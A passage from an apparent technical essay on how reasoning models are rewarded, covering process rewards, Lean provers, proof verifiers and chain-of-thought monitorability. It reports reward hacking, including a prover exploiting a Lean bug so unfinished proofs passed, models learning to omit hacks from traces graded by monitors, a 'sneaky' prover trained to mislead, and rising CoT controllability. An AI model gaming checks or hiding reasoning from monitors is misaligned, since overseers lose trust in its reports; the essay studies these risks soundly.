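Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every c in the group, or multiplying every c by the same positive factor, leaves these advantages unchanged. A trick that inflates c equally for all attempts therefore doesn't increase any attempt's advantage.

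The proof doesn't cover padding, which inflates one attempt more than another. Suppose a group consists of two wrong attempts, one with three steps scored 0.9 each and one with ten trivial steps scored 0.8 each. The first step of the padded attempt gets an advantage of +1.81, while every step of the short one gets a negative advantage. Even a style that raised all step scores by 0.1 would favour early steps in long traces, because the increases add up across steps.

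In practice the gate limits the damage, as this comparison of the 1.5-billion-parameter models suggests:

| Reward | AMC | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers (GRPO) | 15.1 | 71.1 | 39.8 |
| Product of PRM scores, always | 3.6 | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all attempts fail | 25.3 | 71.0 | 39.6 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 7.2 | 67.7 | 34.0 |
| VeriGate | 27.7 | 72.1 | 41.6 |

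Most of the benefit came from the gate. Even the crude product, which ruined the model when applied to every problem, did no harm when gated and improved results on AMC.

Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate's average relative gain over GRPO was about 20 per cent for the small model and 12 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter one. In percentage points, the average gains were 3.0 and 1.6. The relative figures are larger because small improvements on low scores count heavily. Solving one more of AIME's 30 problems, for example, raises the score from 6.67 to 10 per cent, which is a 50 per cent relative gain. With the small model, Dr. GRPO, a variant with no PRM, scored 44.4 per cent on MATH-500, higher than VeriGate.

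Both methods stop a flawed PRM's scores from overriding the answer key, but neither does much to discourage unsound traces that reach the right answer. VeriGate treats the unsound trace, 12 − 4 = 8, exactly as GRPO does. PROGRS gives it a slightly smaller advantage than the sound solution, +1.20 instead of +1.45 in the example, so training still reinforces it. If all four attempts end in 8, PROGRS can still give the sound ones a larger advantage, but only if the PRM scores them higher.

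### What gets past the filter

A model that learns from a fixed set of traces can't exploit a reward, but the answer filter that selected the traces can still favour bad reasoning. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's traces use a trick that always passes the filter, and the other 95 per cent are honest attempts that pass 30 per cent of the time. After filtering, the trick makes up 15 per cent of the training set. If the model reproduces that mixture and developers repeat the process, the trick's share rises to 37 per cent in the second set and 66 per cent in the third. Repeated filtering therefore works much like RL on final answers and can be gamed in the same ways.

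Removing every bad output from the training data may not prevent hacking either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a model solved tasks under instructions that encouraged hacking. After the experimenters threw out every solution that contained a hack, deleted the instructions, and fine-tuned the model on what remained, it hacked more often than before.

The paper's explanation is that, under the original instructions, the model thought about hacking more than usual in its reasoning traces, even when it ended up solving the task properly. For example, the model might consider special-casing the tests, decide against it and write working code. The label on the output is correct, but fine-tuning on the trace also teaches the model to consider the hack. STaR deletes its hints in a similar way.

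A developer could also filter the reasoning, but Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, give reason to doubt that this will always work. They studied a version of Google's Gemini trained only with SFT. Two of its traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, came largely from the teacher model that wrote the training responses. For some small sets of prompts, having another teacher write the responses removed the traits, but dropping the prompts from training did not.

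So the traits did not come from a few examples that a filter could find. Engels and Nanda discuss seven possible explanations, including subliminal learning, where a student picks up a trait from a teacher's text that is unrelated to that trait. Date confusion and blackmail are not errors in mathematical reasoning, and nobody has shown that unsound methods spread in the same way. But the result suggests that a teacher's general behavior matters, and that developers may do better to fix the teacher than to filter its output.

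### Visibility and cost

| Signal | Where gaming shows | Main remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward | In the trace, if someone reads it | Stricter matchers, open-ended answers, hidden test cases | Small for each loophole, but no reliable fix for reward-seeking |
| Step reward | In the training curves, as PRM scores rise and accuracy doesn't | Minimum-form credit, or a rule that keeps final answers in charge | Running a PRM, and sometimes retraining it |
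| Imitation | In tests of the finished model | Checking steps, or a different teacher | New traces |

Gaming is easiest to notice with a process reward model (PRM), at least where an answer key exists, because developers can plot the PRM's scores alongside final-answer accuracy during training. Preventing it takes substantial resources, though VeriGate reduces them somewhat by using the PRM only for groups in which every attempt fails.

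With final-answer reward, developers can't detect a hack from the score alone, because the hack raises it. Someone has to read the traces, which are an incomplete record. On evaluations designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. They also cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness when neither the prompt nor the trace mentioned grading. Yu and colleagues found that on many simple tasks the trace was irrelevant to the answer, in which case reading it reveals little about how the model reached that answer.

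Hacking is hardest to detect when a model is trained by imitation. In the perfect-labels experiment, every output in the training set was clean, and the rise in hacking became apparent only in tests of the trained model. By that point the developer has paid for the traces and the training, and may have to replace the teacher and start again.

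## What changes when a checker reads the whole proof?

A final-answer matcher ignores the reasoning, and a learned PRM can misjudge it. Mathematics allows a stricter check because people and models can write proofs in a formal language, and a program can then verify each step. Much recent work on AI provers uses one such language, Lean.

### The pens problem in Lean

If p is the price of one pen, the problem and a proof look like this:

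```
theorem twelve_pens (p : ℚ) (h : 3 * p = 2) : 12 * p = 8 := by
  have packs : 12 * p = 4 * (3 * p) := by ring
  linarith
```

The first line gives the statement, in which p is a rational number, h is the assumption that three pens cost 2, and the claim is that twelve pens cost 8. The other two lines are the proof. The word `have` introduces an intermediate claim, here that twelve pens cost as much as four packs of three. `ring` and `linarith` are tactics, commands that build a piece of the proof automatically. `ring` proves algebraic identities, and `linarith` combines linear equations and inequalities.

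Lean's tactics can be complicated and contain bugs, but the proof's correctness doesn't depend on them. Each tactic produces a fully detailed argument, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows by Lean's rules.

To use the subtraction, someone could change the middle line to `12 * p = 12 - 4`. `ring` would then fail, because that equation is not an algebraic identity. `linarith` could still prove it, but only by using the price in `h`, which happens to make the equation true. For fifteen pens, the equation `15 * p = 15 - 4` is false, so no tactic could prove it.

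### One reward for every step

Provers usually earn 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 if it doesn't. Like a final-answer reward, this is one number per attempt, but a proof earns 1 only if every step is valid. Final-answer and step rewards are therefore equivalent here as tests of correctness.

Credit assignment is still a problem. GRPO penalises the good steps of a failed proof along with the bad ones, and a proof of several hundred lines can fail because of an error in its last line.

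A failure also carries less information than a pass. The mathematics may be wrong, or the model may have misnamed a lemma or run out of time, and a pass/fail reward is the same in each case. *Magenta* (2026) uses a language model to sort failed Lean proofs into mathematical errors and coding errors. A failure counts as mathematical only if the reasoning or the claimed answer is false or insufficient, so a correct argument that the model can't yet express in Lean counts as a coding error.

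Lean can also report after each tactic whether it worked and what is left to prove. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, says that pass/fail is the primary reward for provers and that some researchers add error messages as an extra signal. If every accepted tactic earned a reward, a model could collect a hundred rewards by proving that 12 − 4 = 8 a hundred times. Lean can certify that a step is valid, but estimating whether it brings the proof closer to completion takes something like the sampled completions used for PRMs.

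### How a prover trains

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe a training process built on expert iteration:

1. Collect problems stated in Lean. Some come from existing collections, and language models translate others from ordinary mathematics, which researchers call autoformalisation.
2. Have the current best model attempt the problems that earlier rounds left unsolved.
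3. Run Lean on the attempts and keep the proofs it accepts.
4. Fine-tune the model on the accepted proofs and repeat.

Training on proofs that pass a checker is close to STaR, but the filter checks the proof instead of the final answer. The model still gets no training signal from problems it never solves, which is why STaR added hints.

Ren and colleagues' remedy is to split hard theorems into easier ones. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, plans the proof in words and then writes a Lean sketch, which is a series of `have` claims. Each claim ends in `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean read an unfinished proof. In the pens example, the sketch would have `sorry` in place of `by ring`. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then fills the gaps one at a time and can use the earlier claims as assumptions. The subgoals also become training problems, which gives the model easier theorems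 to succeed on. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's formal prover, similarly trains on variations of a hard problem when trying to solve it.

When the small prover couldn't prove a theorem in one go but managed to fill every gap in the proof, Ren and colleagues joined the finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's written plan. They collected hundreds of these examples and fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model on them, along with proofs from expert iteration. They then trained the model with GRPO, using 256 theorems per round, 32 attempts at each and a pass/fail reward. If a model can prove a theorem 1 per cent of the time, all 32 attempts fail 72 per cent of the time, and the model learns nothing from those attempts. So they chose theorems that were hard but that the model could still prove.

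The model's proofs often departed from its plan, so early in training a second reward penalised proofs that left out the planned lemmas. This small amount of process supervision improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. The extra reward concerned only the structure of the proof, since Lean already checked its correctness.

Ren and colleagues tested the models on miniF2F, whose 244 test problems range from school algebra to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and on PutnamBench, which has 658 problems from an undergraduate competition. Each model could write Lean code directly or reason in words first:

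| Model and mode | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 8,192 attempts | PutnamBench problems solved, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Lean only | 55.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% | 23 |
| 7B, words first | 58.6% | 75.6% | 82.0% | 11 |
| 671B, Lean only | 59.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% | 16 |
| 671B, words first | 61.9% | 82.4% | 88.9% | 49 |

Reasoning in words helped on miniF2F but took about ten times as many tokens. The small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems in Lean-only mode, a result that doesn't fit this pattern and was partly due to a bug.

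Provers improved quickly. In *PutnamBench* (2024), GPT-4 proved one of the 640 problems then available in Lean, with ten attempts at each. Lin reports in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that a 32-billion-parameter model solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts at each. Lin puts the large DeepSeek model's total at 47 instead of 49. Lin's model reached 88.1 per cent on miniF2F with 32 attempts, and 90.4 per cent when it could correct its own proofs.

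### Lean doesn't check the plan

The text a prover writes before its Lean code is an ordinary reasoning trace. The pass/fail reward applies to that trace only indirectly, because the Lean proof serves as its final answer.

A model's written reasoning can contain an error that its Lean proof does not, as in an example from Ren and colleagues. The problem, from the 1992 IMO, asks for integers 1 < p < q < r such that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. In one case the model correctly derives 12qr − 24q − 24r + 28 = 0, then concludes that (3q − 6)(4r − 8) = −47. The right-hand side should be 20. The model then says there are no solutions because the left side is at least 72, an argument that also works with the correct value. In the Lean proof, an automatic tactic for inequalities handles this case, so the kernel never checks the incorrect equation.

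Lean code that passes the kernel can still be hard to read. This proof runs to about nine pages, as one user noted in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) started on the Lean community's chat server. Another user quoted twelve consecutive lines in which the model proves three times that p equals 2. Even if every line is valid, a reader has to work to find the idea of the proof.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

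The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses the intended problem. In the pens example, replacing ℚ with ℕ makes p a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3p = 2, so the assumption is contradictory and any conclusion follows from it. Lean would then accept a proof that twelve pens cost 100 dollars.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in five widely used benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Lean's operations must return a value for every input, so 2 / 0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers. Other errors come from translation. One theorem about vector spaces lacks the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, and the Lean version of another problem omits the question of when equality occurs.

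Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These totals include some problems more than once because the variants overlap. The rate of proven faults varies a lot between benchmarks. FormalMath, the largest, had 141 in 5,560 problems. ProverBench, which Ren and colleagues released with their prover, had 208 in 325, but 199 of these were axioms or `sorry` placeholders in the files.

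Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of them, and after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores. Harmonic's prover Aristotle resolved one of Paul Erdős's problems by finding a trivial proof of a weaker version than he meant.

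In training, impossible statements mostly waste compute, because every attempt in the GRPO group fails and the group produces no update. Contradictory and weakened statements are more harmful, because a model can earn full reward by exploiting the contradiction or proving the easier version. This is reward hacking, even though Lean checks the proof correctly.

A person or a language model has to check what a formal statement means. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) includes instructions for a model to reject a formal statement if the theorem holds in ordinary mathematics but fails because of a Lean convention such as 1 / 0 = 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on 92 problems from sets with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real. It can therefore help decide which statements a person should check first, but it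 can't replace the person.

### The proofs that never reached the kernel

Ren and colleagues noticed that their small model did surprisingly well on PutnamBench in Lean-only mode. It solved 13 problems that the large model missed, and it often handled the sizes of finite sets with functions that the large model didn't use. They reported this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and printed two of the proofs.

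Lean users examined the proofs more closely within a day of the release. One of the printed proofs concerns an n × n table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are orthogonal. The task is to show that any a × b block containing only 1s satisfies ab ≤ n. The proof never uses the orthogonality. It rewrites the inequality in terms of set sizes and then calls `apply?`, a tactic that helps people search Lean's library while they work. If `apply?` finds nothing that completes the proof, it leaves a gap equivalent to `sorry`, and the inequality remains unproved.

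Lean should have reported the gap, and Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* why it didn't. In Lean 4.9.0, the version that Ren and colleagues used, combining `apply?` with a certain change of type level triggered a bug in the front end, the part of Lean that reads the code and reports errors. Lean then gave no warning about the gap and never passed the theorem to the kernel. The set-size functions could cause that change of level. The bug affected at least three proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench. One user rechecked all the published miniF2F proofs in the same version of Lean and at first found nothing wrong.

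Nobody has published a training record showing when the model learned the trick. Rute and *LeanTree* (2025) both attribute it to the model's training, which is plausible because a proof that only seems to pass gets the same reward as one that really passes. The trick probably had little effect on the main results. Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by one problem at most, but was more suspicious of the small model's PutnamBench results.

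Lean's developers fixed the bug, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues give 4.20.0 as the first version without it. Even in the old version, the command `#print axioms`, which lists the assumptions behind a theorem, would have caught the problem by reporting that the theorem didn't exist. LeanTree bans `apply?` by default. SafeVerify, a stricter checker listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, also guards against added axioms and proofs that tamper with Lean's environment.

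Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks both during training and in the final test, because a model trained with RL will exploit any loophole that raises its reward. They also warn about `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on Lean's whole compiler instead of the kernel alone, and about benchmark files that mark unsolved theorems with `sorry`. Lean adds such a theorem to its list of known facts, so a prover could cite it instead of proving it.

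The kernel can have bugs. Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* reported one in August 2026 that let a malicious program obtain a proof of 0 = 1. But once someone finds a bug in a proof checker, developers can fix it and recheck the old proofs.

### Formal steps in an ordinary solution

Writing a complete Lean proof is a lot of work for a problem that takes a few lines of logic. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) introduces a compromise called PRoSFI. The model writes its reasoning as a list of records, each of which contains:

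- a label for the step
- the facts and earlier steps it depends on
- its conclusion, in a formal language
- the logical rule that leads to the conclusion

A program turns each record into a separate problem of checking whether the conclusion follows from the facts, so the model doesn't have to write formal proofs. For harder steps, the checker can use a formal prover such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The trace earns the full reward of 1 only if every step passes.

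How much a passed check reveals about the model's reasoning depends on the size of the steps and the strength of the prover. A trace that goes straight from "three pens cost 2 dollars" to "twelve pens cost 8 dollars" is valid, and a strong prover could confirm it. The prover could also confirm a trace that gives the total as 12 − 4, unless the checker also enforces the stated rule. The reward would then certify that the conclusion follows, but the prover would have supplied the reason instead of the model. Limiting steps to simple named rules avoids this but makes traces longer.

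Other researchers check steps without a theorem prover. Kim and colleagues rewarded checkable claims about chess and arithmetic. They cite verifiable process reward models, which Pronesti and others developed around the same time. Those models apply to tasks whose steps already have a fixed structure, unlike the chess analysis.

### Judging proofs in ordinary language

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language and to judge them. They abandoned final-answer reward because a right answer can come from bad reasoning, and because a task like "prove that ab ≤ n" has no final answer to match. They add that models trained on final answers judge proofs poorly, often accepting ones with obvious flaws.

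The first component is a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error scores 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs of competition problems, and the verifier trained with GRPO to match their scores. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

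1 − |s′ − s|

multiplied by 0 if the output has the wrong format.

This is a final-answer reward for judging, so the verifier can correctly give a bad proof a score of 0 while pointing to a flaw that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws the verifier lists exist and justify its score. Experts again provided the training scores. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented flaw lowers the verifier's reward even if its score for the proof is right.

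The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured that quality and had also supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

### A prover that marks its own work

The verifier's score then becomes the reward for a proof generator. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They made self-assessment part of the reward:

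reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment

The proof score comes from the verifier. If the self-assessment is otherwise perfect, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

An accurate self-assessment earns more reward than an inflated one, whatever the quality of the proof. A model gets some reward for admitting that it can't solve a problem, and if it spots a mistake in its own proof, it can earn more by fixing the mistake first.

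The formula is less effective at encouraging a model to express doubt. Suppose the generator estimates a 60 per cent chance that its proof is complete and a 40 per cent chance that it is worthless. The part in brackets averages 0.6 if the generator claims a score of 1 and 0.5 if it claims 0.5, so it does best by giving the more likely verdict with full confidence.

As the generator improves, its mistakes get subtler and the verifier needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw. A proof gets a low label if the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave it the lowest score, and a label of 1 if it confirms no reported flaw. The procedure sends unclear cases to an expert or discards them. In the last two rounds it replaced human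 labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

DeepSeek gave up on learned PRMs while developing R1, partly because of the resources needed to retrain them. DeepSeekMath-V2, however, keeps retraining its verifier on the generator's latest proofs. This should make any one weakness harder to exploit for long, but unlike Lean, the verifier can't guarantee that a proof is correct.

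For the hardest competition problems, the generator started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then used the analyses that had found flaws to revise the best proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. If each analysis has a 10 per cent chance of finding a given flaw and the analyses are independent, all 64 will miss it about 0.1 per cent of the time, but repeated analyses won't catch a flaw that the model never recognises.

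Human experts graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025 and four at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. Both results reached gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

Formal provers had reached similar results. According to Shao and colleagues, AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level at IMO 2024 using a great deal of computation, and Seed-Prover, which writes Lean, solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025. Lean certifies Seed-Prover's proofs, while DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so they need no translation.

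The expert grades are the best evidence for DeepSeekMath-V2 because they don't depend on its own verifier. Shao and colleagues also report that it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, in every area from algebra to geometry. But the final verifier graded those proofs, and of the three models, only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy a verifier of that kind.

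## Does the reasoning stay readable and honest?

Final-answer reward does not depend on how legible or monitorable the reasoning is, so any change in either is a side effect. Step rewards do depend on the trace, but usually only on whether it is correct.

### Mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced traces that were hard to read and often mixed Chinese and English. Its reward did not depend on the wording of the reasoning, so a solution to the pens problem that changed language halfway through received the same reward as one entirely in English.

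For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, which is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. A trace of 200 words with 30 in another language would earn 0.85. In a test on a smaller model, consistency gradually declined during training without this reward and held steady with it. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, while coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people prefer traces they can read. Mixing languages may have helped the model a little, or the language reward may have competed with the reward for correct answers.

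Counting words in the right language tests only one part of legibility. R1's traces were still long and repetitive, and in a survey by Bhambri and colleagues, readers found them by far the most demanding of four kinds of trace.

### Solutions that people struggled to check

OpenAI had seen a related problem a year earlier, before long reasoning traces were common. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only right answers. Accuracy rose, but people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as judging those of a less heavily optimised model.

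Their remedy was a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the next round begins.

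Over the rounds, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although they had taken no part in the training. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the game also produced a model that was good at misleading people. Training for legibility through the game also raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone.

### Can a weaker model use the trace?

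Roytburg and colleagues tested reasoning traces rather than the finished solutions used in the prover-verifier game. They gave a weaker model, either Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B, progressively longer openings of each trace and asked it to finish the trace.

Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy across all the openings. If the weak model fails with openings of up to 40 per cent of the trace and succeeds with longer ones, the trace scores about 0.6. If it succeeds only with the whole trace, the score is close to zero.

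A trace that began with "the answer is 8" would score very well on this measure, so a second measure captures how evenly the useful information is spread. For each trace, Roytburg and colleagues record which of 50 possible points is the first at which the weak model succeeds. They divide the entropy of these points across all the traces by its maximum, log 50. The result is 0 if the weak model always first succeeds at the same point, 0.41 if the first successes are spread equally over five points, and 1 if they are spread equally over all fifty.

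The test covered 84,396 traces from twelve open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles of a law school entrance exam. A rank of 1 is best:

| Model | Accuracy, % | Transfer rank | Evenness rank | Brevity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
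| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues write in their abstract that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer, and −0.37 after controlling for length. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are also among the four most accurate models, and they rank first and third. The overall ranks in the table give a correlation of only about −0.17, and leaving out the two GPT-OSS models changes it to +0.27. So stronger models don't reliably write more legible traces, but the evidence that they write less legible ones depends heavily on the GPT-OSS models.

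The comparison also can't isolate the effect of final-answer reward, because the twelve models differ in size, data and every stage of training. Measuring transfer on one model before and after RL would isolate it better.

The trade-off between length and usefulness is clearer. OpenReasoning-32B's traces averaged 5,716 tokens and were more useful to the weak models than Gemma-3-12B's, which averaged 686. DeepSeek-R1's high rank for transfer also shows how much legibility depends on the reader. A weak model can pick up a necessary step from a long, repetitive trace that a person would find exhausting to read.

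The transfer ranking stayed similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only openings that did not yet contain the right answer; its average correlation with the original ranking was 0.84. The two weak models also largely agreed with each other. Transfer helped predict how well weak monitors could verify traces in mathematics and logic, but was less informative for traces that depend on facts. Scores from open reward models did not correspond to transfer, so a developer who trained on them would have little reason to expect more usable traces.

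### A gain that depends on the training data

A trace that helps another model solve the problem may still omit something a safety monitor needs. Several teams had noticed that traces became more informative to monitors early in RLVR, even though the reward didn't depend on this. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested when this happens.

Two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, were trained with GRPO and rewarded only for accuracy and format. The training problems came from mathematics, code, science, instruction following or a mixture of these. Instruction-following problems test whether a response obeys stated constraints.

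Most of the monitorability tests add a hint to a question and check whether it changes the model's answer. Another language model, the monitor, then has to recognise the hint's influence from the trace. The score, called g-mean², comes from earlier work at OpenAI:

g-mean² = share of influenced cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it clears

If the monitor flags 80 per cent of the influenced cases and clears 75 per cent of the others, it scores 0.6. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25 on average.

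This table shows the average change in the score for the two models, on tests of science, code and general knowledge:

| Training problems | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

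The early figures are probably a little high, because each is the best result from several checkpoints and some checkpoints will do well by chance. But the differences between kinds of data are substantial. Training on mathematics alone produced an early gain that later shrank. Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly lowered its score on science and considerably lowered its scores on code and on a test of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

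Adding instruction-following problems at the end also helped. Xiong and colleagues trained models on the other three kinds of problems for 600 steps and then on instruction following for another 600. Qwen3-4B's peak score was 0.639 with this schedule, compared with 0.542 without any instruction-following problems. The small model's peak score rose from 0.420 to 0.566. The two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, which may account for some of the difference.

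Better reasoning did not explain the gains in monitorability. Accuracy rose in most runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and changed sign between models and subjects. The gains were associated with more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, but not with a stronger dependence of the answer on the trace, which Yu and colleagues measured with CIR.

Because the hints are in the prompt, a model that refers to its prompt more often will probably mention a hint more often too. Its score could then rise without its traces becoming any more informative about misconduct that no hint suggested.

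The gains were also smallest under conditions that developers of strong reasoning models often want. Allowing longer responses could reduce the gains even when accuracy improved, and training on very hard problems produced almost none. Monitorability was lower on harder test problems too.

These tests can be noisy, because a hint that rarely changes the answer leaves few influenced cases to detect. Xiong and colleagues excluded tests where the hint changed fewer than 5 per cent of answers, but 5 per cent of their 60 AIME problems is only three. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released a filtering method meant to make such estimates less sensitive to noise, along with most of OpenAI's test data.

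### The ability to reveal less

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, reaches a more worrying conclusion by measuring something else. Instead of asking how much a trace reveals, it examines two abilities that could allow a model to reveal less:

- No-CoT capability is how well the model reasons without writing anything down. A model that can work out the price of twelve pens internally doesn't need to show the calculation.
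- CoT controllability is how well the model can deliberately reshape its trace. For example, it might solve the pens problem by division while obeying an instruction never to mention division in its reasoning.

OpenAI found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Models that predict text better before further training are also better at reasoning without a trace, and some architecture changes improve this ability too. OpenAI calls controllability and reasoning without a trace imperfect proxies, but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

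Imitating a teacher's traces is a form of training on model-generated data, so the finding about controllability may apply to imitation as well as RL. Switching from final-answer rewards to imitation would not necessarily avoid the problem.

The November result also complicates OpenAI's earlier finding, from March 2026, that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their traces even when told someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and further post-training. The effect of RL therefore seems to depend on the kind of RL or the model, so developers have to measure it each time.

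A model's control over its reasoning traces can easily go unnoticed. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when it was released, because the benchmark for controllability did not exist yet.

Xiong and colleagues' results and OpenAI's can both be right. RLVR might make a model more likely to mention a hint in ordinary use while also making it better at leaving the hint out when it tries to. The scale also differs, since Xiong and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters for at most 1,200 steps, while OpenAI is concerned about far more capable models.

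Reports on recent models give some support to OpenAI's view. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) describes safety researchers' concern that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. For *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitoring depends on during the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Neither report separates the effect of RL from that of pretraining or architecture.

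### When graders can read the trace

One advantage of final-answer rewards is that they don't score the reasoning trace. Training a model to produce traces that look well-behaved can teach it to leave its misconduct out of them.

Google measured an effect of this kind in a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions during the run, while mentions of hacking in the traces fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. Most hacks were therefore still visible at the end, but a monitor that relied on the trace would have missed about three times as large a share as at the start. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the traces, mentions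 of hacking stayed roughly constant.

Developers who want to keep traces useful therefore try to hide them from graders during RL. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had sometimes failed.

Anthropic found that a technical error exposed reasoning traces to the reward function in about 8 per cent of RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts two earlier cases. In one, a different error affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, involving Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid the exposure.

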